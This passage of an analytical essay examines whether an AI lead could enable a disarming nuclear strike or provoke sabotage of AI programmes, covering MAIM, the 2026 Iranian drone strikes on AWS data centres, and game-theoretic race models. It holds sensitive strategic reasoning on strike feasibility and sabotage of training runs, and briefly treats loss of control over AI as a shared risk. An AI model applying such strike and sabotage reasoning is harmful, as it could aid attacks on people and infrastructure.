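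The attacker also has to destroy the rival's other weapons before the rival can launch them. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could reach even inland targets in under ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would probably need at least fifteen to understand the warning and order a response. A cyberattack on early-warning systems could delay them further.

Whatever survived would then have to get past missile defences. Current defences are far too weak. The United States has 44 interceptors designed for this job, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. Pimpale argues that AI could cut costs enough for a superpower to afford thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in space. Turning a sufficient AI lead into a working capability would take an estimated two to five years.

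There is some precedent for a nuclear deterrent being less secure than its owner thinks. According to Pimpale, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, and a secret study in 1983 suggested that, on generous assumptions, it might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. But the United States didn't attack, and being able to track submarines on most days didn't guarantee that it could sink every one on the day of an attack.

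### Why 95% is not enough

The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, up from the low 200s in 2020, and might have 1,000 by 2030. If a strike destroyed 95% of 600 warheads, 30 would survive. The table shows how the outcome changes as the strike becomes more effective. The last column assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'.

| Share of warheads destroyed | Average survivors out of 600 | Average survivors out of 1,000 | Chance of destroying all 600 |
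|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 50 | almost zero |
| 99% | 6 | 10 | about 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 1 | about 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 0.1 | about 94% |

Many real warheads share a submarine or a base, so their chances of survival would not be independent. Suppose instead that all 600 were on 20 submarines, with 30 on each, and the attacker had a 95% chance of sinking each submarine. The average number of surviving warheads would still be 30, but the attacker would have a 36% chance of destroying all 600 warheads. In the other 64% of cases, at least one submarine would escape with its 30 warheads.

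Missile defence changes the result more than any plausible improvement in the strike. If the United States fired its 44 interceptors at 30 surviving warheads, and they performed as expected, about ten warheads would still get through. A defence that stopped 95% of them would let through only one or two. This is why Pimpale treats missile defence as what makes the plan workable. These figures ignore decoys, which would help the warheads get through, and they assume that China could launch every surviving warhead at the United States, which it probably could not.

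Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, discuss this problem in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). They argue that most leaders would not attempt a disarming strike unless they were certain it would work, because even a small surviving fraction of the enemy's nuclear weapons could do unacceptable damage. Certainty is hard to get because nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target. A president would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons while relying on an AI system to have located all of the enemy's.

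Fearon makes a similar point about complexity. A disarming strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to work as planned the first time. If it depended on 1,000 separate steps and each was 99.9% reliable, the chance that all would work would be about 37%. Planners would add backups, but they could not be sure that the backups would fail independently or that the 99.9% estimate was right.

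### Could the defender keep up?

The case against a decisive lead is very strong if the trailing power has time to react. Submarines are already hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that cheap countermeasures can undo expensive progress. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An army can put nets over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster.

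States could also respond more drastically. Fearon mentions moving missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy submarines can't follow. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state might smuggle nuclear bombs into its rival's territory in advance. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to have been partly a response to American missile defence. I find this a persuasive argument that the deterrent would survive, but it doesn't fully reassure me, because a bomb hidden in a foreign city could easily start the war it was meant to prevent.

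Fearon also objects that people can always imagine an AI that defeats the latest countermeasure, and that no sensible policy follows if the AI is allowed any power. This is fair, but it applies less to Pimpale's scenario, which relies on known technologies becoming much cheaper. There, the two disagree mostly about speed. Pimpale expects the leader's superior AI to let it answer countermeasures faster than the rival can produce them, but accepts that preserving the ability to retaliate is much easier than defending against retaliation.

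On Pimpale's own numbers, the hardware route looks much less abrupt. If the lead is seven months and the programme takes two to five years, the trailing power would reach the leader's starting level of AI with between 17 months and more than four years left to use it on decoys, quieter submarines or additional warheads. The leader would still be ahead, but the trailing power has the easier task. The plan would work only if the lead grew a great deal or the programme shrank to months.

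Software could avoid much of this delay. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect dangerous windows to open if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. An AI that made better use of existing satellite images and intercepted signals might create such a window without any visible construction, so a rival might not notice in time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani see cyberattacks as the most plausible way to disable a nuclear response, at least long enough for the attacker to destroy missile launchers and submarines. Pimpale agrees that AI would help most directly with hacking, but thinks success there would be the hardest to guarantee. A failed test of the attack could put the target on alert or accidentally start a nuclear war.

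Even a successful hack would probably disable a rival's command network only temporarily. Fearon argues that the attacker would therefore also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some states have prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for that situation, and the Soviet Union built a system to pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. A cyberattack is the fastest route, but the attacker would still have to find and destroy every weapon.

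### Which leads would be abrupt?

Two conditions decide whether an AI lead would create the abrupt case, in which a rival has a last chance to attack. They are whether the balance of power shifts faster than the rival can respond, and whether the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after the shift.

| | Rival can still retaliate | Rival can no longer retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival has time to respond** | Gradual advantage and an unequal peace | Slow erosion, which could end in a jump if every response fails |
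| **Rival has no time to respond** | Sudden but limited advantage | Abrupt and decisive advantage |

A sudden but limited advantage could still be serious. If AI let the United States disable China's conventional forces around Taiwan, or the reverse, the military balance there could change within months. But the losing side could raise the risk of nuclear war instead of giving way. Fearon compares a contest between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side that cares more can bid higher, whereas in a conventional war the stronger side usually wins. The leader could gain a great deal in regional disputes and still be unable to dictate to its rival, so the trailing power might fight over Taiwan but would not need to fight for its survival.

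Slow erosion is more dangerous than it looks, for the reason given in the submarine example. But the trailing power would usually have years to respond. Within days, it could also make a disarming strike much harder by sending its launchers and submarines out on patrol.

Only a lead in the bottom right of the table creates the full abrupt case. The leader's AI would have to speed up before its rival's did, and the advantage would have to work through software or weapons the leader had already built. It would also have to threaten submarines, mobile launchers and command systems at once, before the rival could disperse its forces. The evidence from 2026 makes the speed-up much more plausible than it was a year ago. I don't think it does the same for the other conditions, because finding a flaw in a cipher is a very different problem from destroying the last 30 warheads. A sudden but limited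 lead currently looks more likely than a decisive one, unless an intelligence explosion widens the gap from months of progress to decades.

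## Could a strike on an AI programme work without starting a general war?

Under Powell's condition, hardly any shift in power could justify starting a general war between nuclear powers, because it would destroy so much. But a trailing power could attack only the leader's AI programme, by sabotaging training runs or bombing a few data centres, and hope that the leader would not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

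A simple inequality helps to judge that gamble. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an established model. Let q be the chance that the leading power gains a decisive advantage if its rival leaves it alone, and L the rival's loss if that happens. A strike has a chance s of preventing this and a chance e of starting a general war, which would cost W. Doing nothing has an expected loss of qL, while striking has an expected loss of (1 − s)qL + eW. Striking is better if:

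s·q·L > e·W

Suppose q = 0.3, s = 0.6, e = 0.1 and W = 1. If domination would be as bad as general war, the strike avoids an expected loss of 0.18 and adds one of 0.1, so it lowers the expected loss overall. If domination would be only a quarter as bad, the strike avoids a loss of 0.045 and still adds 0.1, so it raises the expected loss. The avoided and added losses are equal when domination is about 56% as bad as general war.

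The inequality leaves out the harms of a strike that fall short of general war, including sanctions, conventional retaliation and deaths from the strike itself, so it overstates the case for striking. General war could also break out without a strike, so e should count only the risk that the strike adds. If the chance of general war is 5% without a strike and 12% with one, e is 0.07.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

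The best-known argument that governments will take this gamble is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It describes a stand-off in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. It argues that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

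*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* sets out the argument that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it. An uncontrolled AI is itself a danger, and a rival that controls the AI can use it against everyone else. On this reasoning, other states will act before the project is finished.

Rivals could choose from increasingly severe measures. They could spy on the project to learn how close it was, then use covert operations to spoil its training runs, or open cyberattacks to do more damage. According to a passage that readers discussed under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, some leaders may contemplate physical attacks on data centres if milder measures fail.

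Mutual assured destruction deters by threatening punishment, whereas MAIM deters mainly by making a monopoly on superintelligence hard to win. Suppose the monopoly would be worth 1 to the leader, and racing for it would take resources worth 0.5. If the rival is sure to attempt sabotage and has a 60% chance of success, the leader's expected gain before subtracting those resources is only 0.4, so it should stay out. If the leader thinks there is only an even chance that the rival will attempt sabotage, the expected gain rises to 0.7 and the leader should race. When both sides believe the threat, neither races and neither has to carry it out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this would be more stable than an open race.

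Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that sabotage will hold back a race from the recommendation that governments welcome this. One reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that Hendrycks and his co-authors blur the two by presenting what they want to happen as inevitable.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader:

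1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70% likely).
2. Given that fear, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the prediction comes true. The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sets back the American programme and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney does not estimate how many of those refusals would end in general war. If a quarter of them did, a successful Chinese attack would carry a 10% risk of general war, the same as e in the example.

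These estimates come from a debate that followed *Superintelligence Strategy*. The critics included Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr at RAND, David Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Peter Wildeford, who wrote with Delaney. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to them. Delaney weighs the arguments from both sides without attributing each one to its author.

### How likely is domination, and how bad would it be?

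Delaney stresses that the gap in capability is what counts, and there may never be a large one. Reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself give the United States control over anyone. If progress is fairly slow, or if China can keep stealing the weights of American models (the learned numbers that make a model work) deep into an intelligence explosion, China can follow close behind and has no need to attack. Its shortage of chips might still hold it back.

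Very fast progress could also prevent an attack, because China might not notice in time. Delaney thinks China would have both something to fear and time to respond if the transition took months to years. Chinese spies could probably follow much of what happened inside American laboratories, but foreseeing what an unprecedented technology will do is far harder than stealing its design. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. A government acts on its own estimate of q, and Beijing's might stay low until late in the race.

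The size of L is just as uncertain. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let the United States get its way while giving up almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, subduing China might divert resources from an economic boom and sacrifice valuable trade. If some Chinese warheads had survived, the attempt would also put American cities at risk. Washington might decide that subduing China wasn't worth it. But Delaney also points out that the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests.

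L also depends on whose loss is counted. A ruling party that expected the leader to remove it from power might think this nearly as bad as general war. Most of the country's citizens would presumably rather live under a different government than die in a nuclear exchange. With the numbers in the example, the party would strike against most citizens' wishes.

If the danger is that humans could lose control of the leader's AI, rulers and citizens would face the same loss, and L could be as large as W for both.

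### Would a strike stop the programme?

Bombing computers would not destroy the leader's knowledge or hidden copies of its models. One objection to MAIM is therefore that the leader would carry on in protected underground sites or spread its training runs across many places. The reply is that most of the computing power now sits in a few large sites that are hard to defend. Protecting it would take the leader time and money, which might let the rival catch up anyway.

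That reply is weaker if training a leading model takes less computing power than outsiders supposed, because the leader could then build the next one with fewer surviving sites. Kaplan reported that this was true of Anthropic's recent models. A strike would still slow the leader down, since its researchers also need computers for their experiments.

A strike would more often delay a programme than end it, but even a short delay could matter. At the pace METR reported, the length of task that models can handle roughly triples in six months. A six-month delay would cancel most of a seven-month lead, provided the attacker's own laboratories kept working at full speed.

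But the leader would rebuild, and the attacker might have to strike again. If each strike delayed the programme by six months and carried a 10% risk of general war, four strikes over two years would carry a 34% risk. With q at 0.3, even a campaign that was certain to prevent domination would be worth that risk only if domination was worse than general war.

Waiting for clearer evidence of danger could leave a government with less to gain from a strike. Suppose a rival's AI programme has a 30% chance of leading to domination, and an early strike has a 60% chance of preventing it. After a breakthrough, the chance of domination rises to 90%, but copies of the model have spread and a strike has only a 10% chance of working. The early strike lowers the chance of domination by 18 percentage points and the late one by 9.

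Cyberattack looks like the safer way to gain time, but cyber weapons have rarely had broad and lasting effects, according to Sulmeyer (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*. Sulmeyer's explanation is that attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do and to gather enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer argues that AI agents could change this. In a contest over AI, however, the trailing power would have the weaker agents, and the leader could use its stronger ones for defence.

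Sabotage can also work by making a country distrust its own models. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use its models for military work, which it would need to do to gain a decisive advantage. This might not slow research, but it could delay the shift in military power that China feared.

The choice between a cyberattack and a missile strike depends on how bad the attacker thinks domination would be. Suppose the cyberattack has a 20% chance of success and a 1% risk of general war, while the missile strike has a 60% chance of success and a 10% risk. The table shows the expected benefit of each when q is 0.3, again counting general war as a loss of 1.

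| How bad domination would be, compared with general war | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 0.005 | −0.055 |
| Half as bad | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Equally bad | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A cyberattack is worth trying in all three cases, though only barely in the first. The missile strike becomes the better choice once domination is more than three-quarters as bad as general war. So a frightened government has reason to use riskier methods even if it fully understands the risks.

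### What happened when Iran hit data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iran attacked data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division. According to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), Amazon said that drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby. The attacks damaged the buildings and interrupted their power supply.

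Amazon divides its Emirati network into three zones so that one can take over if another fails. The Iranian drone attack knocked two of them offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The article cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes failures in banking and payment services. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* reports that Amazon's services in the region had still not returned to normal ten days later.

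The attack is good evidence that a much weaker country can disable large commercial data centres with drones. It is less useful for judging whether bombing can stop an AI programme. The customers who lost service included banks, taxi apps and food-delivery companies, and no account of the attack mentions anyone training an advanced model at these sites. The disruption also lasted ten days, far less than the six-month delay in Delaney's definition.

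Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that it attacked the AWS site in Bahrain because the American armed forces used it. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but that the military has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* states, without giving evidence, that the attacks knocked American warfighting capabilities offline.

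The episode is an even poorer guide to escalation. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iran hit the data centres the day after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, while it was also firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states. Because a war was already under way, the episode cannot show whether such attacks would start one. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation in deciding how to respond.

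### How would the leader respond?

Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and that fear of escalation may stop China from attacking at all. Smaller clashes have happened, as in May 2025, when India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Nuclear powers can therefore use limited force against each other without starting a general war, but neither country was trying to stop the other from gaining permanent dominance, as a state striking an AI programme might be.

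An attack on a data centre would be hard to keep limited. The same building may handle a country's payments, its AI research and some of its military computing, so the victim might think the attacker was preparing for a wider war. Using a missile would add another risk, because a conventional missile crossing the Pacific looks much like a nuclear one on radar, and American leaders might have to decide how to respond before it landed.

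For anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that rivals could sabotage them with fewer deaths. Delaney also suggests that the leader not adopt the strictest possible cybersecurity. Rivals would have less reason to panic if they could see inside a project, and less need for missiles if they could hack it. A leader would find this hard to accept, because weaker security would also let rivals steal its models.

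Critics also object that AI has no clear red line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but the leader could add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, as in Fearon's salami tactics, without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. One reply is that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would ever fire. The comparison is imperfect because each advance in AI might make the leader harder to stop, which isn't true of each Russian flight over the border.

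The other reply is that the attacker can reveal its red lines as it escalates. China would start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate before anything worse. This would also answer those in Washington who thought China was bluffing. They might well think so, because China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on.

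Gradual escalation takes time. If China needed two months at each stage to act, see the effect and wait for a response, four stages would take eight months. That is no problem if the leader's advantage is growing by two points a year, but in the abrupt case China has only six months. It would have to skip the milder stages or start before it was sure of the danger. MAIM therefore offers the least stability in the abrupt case, where the trailing power has the strongest reason to attack.

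The terms an attacker offers matter as much as the damage it does. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but would be more willing to stop if China offered to slow down too. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and a president could present a slowdown as a response to safety concerns at home. But hawks might call any such deal surrender. A public threat of severe retaliation might deter China from striking, but if it failed, the president would find it harder to back down, much as Kennedy felt bound by his warning about missiles in Cuba.

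Bombing another country's civilian AI projects is far outside what governments now consider acceptable, and China might not rethink its policy in time. Delaney answers that strategic ideas can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. A war over Taiwan would make the change easier, because attacks on American data centres would then be one more step in an existing conflict.

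Delaney suggests that Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia has little hope of competing in AI by other means. If so, a deal with China would remove only part of the danger. Mueller, one of the RAND critics, has since co-written a paper proposing a different approach, in which the United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and so give rivals less reason to try one (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026).

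### Planning for an American strike

In most writing about MAIM, China attacks the United States. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, also considers the reverse in the think tank's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). American companies are ahead, but he thinks a surprise Chinese breakthrough could make the United States the "laggard state".

Stokes declines to judge whether or when AGI will arrive, although *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) incorrectly states that he assumes it is inevitable. He asks what would follow if AGI were imminent or already here, and considers four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases may blur together if nobody can observe the moment AGI appears.

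Stokes's options resemble the MAIM ladder. The United States could sabotage China's AGI systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to Dir.bg, a Bulgarian news site, his reason is that states already treat cyberattacks as a more or less normal practice short of war. He calls bombing the most dangerous option and acknowledges that it would cross a major threshold in US-China relations.

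His formal recommendation is more cautious than the headlines about it. He wants the government to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first, and find better ways of tracking progress towards AGI. Theft would be the least violent way to respond to a Chinese lead, since it would let the United States catch up without destroying anything.

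Some of his other findings weaken the case for bombing. Like Fearon, he argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and he thinks turning AGI into power might sometimes be unworkable. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it guides Silicon Valley. Both points suggest a low q. If q were 0.1 instead of 0.3 in the original example, a strike would be worthwhile only if domination were at least two-thirds worse than general war.

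The Chinese press focused more on the talk of bombing than on these qualifications. In Global Times, a state-run newspaper, an opinion writer called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and declared that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. The writer stressed that CNAS is close to official Washington and suggested that its more extreme ideas could later become policy. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) called the proposal utterly reckless in its headline. It objected that the proposal used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian sites and pushed technological competition towards a shooting war.

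Neither article is a government statement or shows what Chinese leaders think. But if those leaders also took the CNAS study as a sign of American intentions, they would have reason to hide or protect their most important AI projects now. If they did, an American strike would be less likely to work, and American planners would find it harder to tell how close China was to AGI. Stokes also recommends talks with China that cover AGI. He thinks the prospects for such talks have improved since May 2026, when the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further discussions.

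## What do models of an AI race say about attack?

Powell's model takes the leading power's rise as given, so it cannot explain why a state would race ahead in AI if doing so might provoke an attack. Other researchers have modelled the race itself, but few of their models include the option to attack. In most of these models, two states choose whether to race or hold back, and each state's payoff measures how good the outcome is for it. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither state would do better by changing only its own choice.

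### Why a reason to race is also a reason to attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and apply them to China. On these assumptions, China cannot tolerate coming second any more than the United States can, so a Chinese government that saw itself losing might attack American data centres and chip factories. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, and hope that fear of a nuclear exchange would limit the American response.

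They think the United States could race without a significant risk of great-power war only if one of three conditions held:

- China has not grasped what superintelligence could do. In that case, they argue, China is not racing and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States can hide how close it is. They doubt this, because China could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
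- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather not risk an attack. That requires a very close race, which leaves neither side time to spare for safety.

Their answer to the first exception is too quick, because a government can also race when it wrongly believes its rival is racing, or when it wants the prize. Rendall and colleagues describe something like this mistake, with many Americans convinced that a race is under way although China is not yet set on one. The second exception may also be more realistic than it looked in 2024. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms could shrink training runs and make a project harder to spot, and Kaplan's figures for recent Claude models offer some support for this.

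Katzke and Futerman's list also leaves out the possibility that China might understand the danger, see it coming, expect to lose and still not attack, because an attack would probably fail or start a general war. They accept that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for China as American superintelligence, so their argument depends on China believing that it could keep the war limited. To support their argument, they cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. But players in a war game don't risk their own cities, so the game probably overstates how willing real governments would be to attack.

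The leader also faces a dilemma over espionage. If China can steal American models, it can keep pace and the lead never becomes decisive. If the United States stops the theft, China has more reason to attack, and the tight security might concentrate the project in a few places that are easier to bomb. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that theft is more likely, because present security can't stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model. They therefore think a huge lead is unlikely, as long as the thief has the skill to use and improve the model. If they are right, the United States also has less reason to race.

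Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. With slower progress, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level. A leader might still pull away gradually, but Katzke and Futerman consider this less likely because the gains would spread across borders, and because the losing states would see the result coming and could steal the technology or attack long before the lead became decisive.

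A slow lead fails to become decisive partly because rivals would use force to stop it, so the gradual case is less peaceful than it sounds. If rivals were too afraid of general war to use force, the lead could keep growing, as it did in some of Sytsma's simulations.

### Mutual sabotage

The usual explanation for dangerous races is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

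*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from this game, with the United States and China as the players. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each state gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. A state then gets 4 instead of 3 by sabotaging a rival that cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 by sabotaging a rival that sabotages. Both states therefore choose sabotage, and each gets 1.

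Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that come out of AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and preemptive strikes. Each of them makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. (If the purpose of a strike is to stop a rival from getting a wonder weapon, it is preventive in the sense of the term that Levy uses.)

Repeated play is a surprising item on that list, because repetition usually helps cooperation. With the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating for ever is worth 30, while cheating once and then facing permanent sabotage is worth only 13. But this depends on the victim being able to punish the cheat. Cheating might instead produce a weapon that leaves the rival helpless, so that the cheat gets 4 in every later period. If the chance of this is above 63%, cheating is worth more than 30 and the threat of punishment no longer deters it.

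When AI progress is gradual, no single act of cheating is likely to leave the rival unable to retaliate, so cooperation can last. But one large advance can end cooperation, even between states that have cooperated for years.

Root's last version of the game adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology. These could lead the two sides to cooperate on nonproliferation, depending on how the shared danger compares with the prize.

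### How the danger changes the game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) build their model around that comparison in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace, which gives less priority to reducing risk and so makes the resulting AGI riskier. Exactly one country will build AGI, and it receives a different payoff from the other.

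An example with invented numbers shows how the level of risk changes the game. AGI is worth 10 to the country that builds it first and 2 to the other. If both countries go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of building it first, while a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. If the winner accelerated, both countries suffer an expected loss of c.

- If c is below 3, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
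- If c is between 3 and 12, each country wants to match the other. Both going slowly is an equilibrium, and so is both accelerating.
- If c is above 12, neither country wants to accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude, in general terms, that countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. If the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

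In their model, someone always builds AGI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, allows both sides to pause indefinitely. If neither builds superintelligence, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one builds it, that side wins unless it loses control of its AI, which is equally disastrous for both. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. To put numbers on this, let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and loss of control −9. The payoffs then depend on how likely the builder is to lose control:

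| What a side does | Its payoff if the chance of losing control is 5% | Its payoff if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 0 | 0 |
| Builds while its rival pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Pauses while its rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Builds, and so does its rival | −0.45 | −1.80 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma and both sides build. At 20%, a side prefers to pause if it expects its rival to pause, because 0 is better than −1, but it still prefers to build if it expects its rival to build, because −1.80 is better than −2.60. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, and both sides prefer the one in which both pause.

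With these payoffs, the game changes when the chance of losing control reaches 10%. If losing control were only as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 50%. The essay quotes Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing, who says that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That figure makes sense only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good. One reader pointed out that an individual leader might see victory as a chance to live far longer, which would make winning worth more and raise the threshold.

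The essay also shows that the changeover point between a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma does not depend on how bad losing would be. But the worse losing would be, the more a state must trust its rival before it will pause. At a 20% risk, and with losing worth −1, a state should pause if it is more than 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing were worth −5, it would need to be more than 71% confident. A trailing power that expects to lose its independence may therefore race even when a better equilibrium exists.

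Katzke and Futerman also describe the race as a trust dilemma, but their example requires much less trust. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) Holding back is then the better choice if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other state will also hold back. They conclude that treaty verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

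That conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, a state would have to think its rival more likely than not to comply. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a well-informed government rationally races. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. A government that cares only about survival would race and accept the 10% risk.

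### What happens when a state can strike

In the AI race games of Abraham and colleagues, the August essay, and Katzke and Futerman, players can only race or pause, so the equilibria don't directly show whether a state would go to war. For comparison, the August essay also includes a game in which two nuclear powers each choose whether to strike. A state that is attacked can still retaliate, but less powerfully than if it had struck first. In each pair below, State A's payoff comes first.

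| | State B refrains | State B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **State A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

If State B refrains, State A gets 0 by refraining and −2 by striking, so it refrains. If State B strikes, State A gets −5 by refraining and −4 by striking, so it strikes. State B reasons in the same way, so the equilibria are mutual restraint and mutual attack. A state should refrain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too.

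An AI lead changes this game by making peace worse for the trailing power. The essay does not model this change, which requires altering only one number. Suppose State B is trailing and expects State A to dominate it if neither side strikes, so that peace is worth −3 to State B instead of 0. State B then has a preventive motive to strike even if it is certain that State A will refrain, because −2 is better than −3. State A can work this out, which gives it a preemptive motive to strike, because striking yields −4 and waiting yields −5. War is therefore the only equilibrium.

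If the lead were smaller, so that peace was worth −1 to State B, mutual restraint would still be an equilibrium, but a more fragile one, because State B would need to think State A more likely than not to refrain. This equilibrium disappears once peace is worth less to State B than striking first, which here means less than −2. A gradual advantage could take years to reach that point, while an abrupt one could pass it in a single step.

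This game therefore has the same basic logic as Powell's condition for war, but it adds the leading power's reaction.

### Deploying first

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before the rival does, and the model includes no military attack. Two states each decide when to deploy, and the game ends when one of them does. If the AGI is safe, the leader takes most or all of the benefit, but if it is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe.

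Tan writes V for the value of AGI, π for the chance that it is safe, D for the cost of a catastrophe to each state, I for the leader's investment and S for the follower's share of the benefit. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys when leading is worth more than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the decision depends only on whether V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π]. Deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which is usually much higher. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Inside it, a state deploys AGI even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first.

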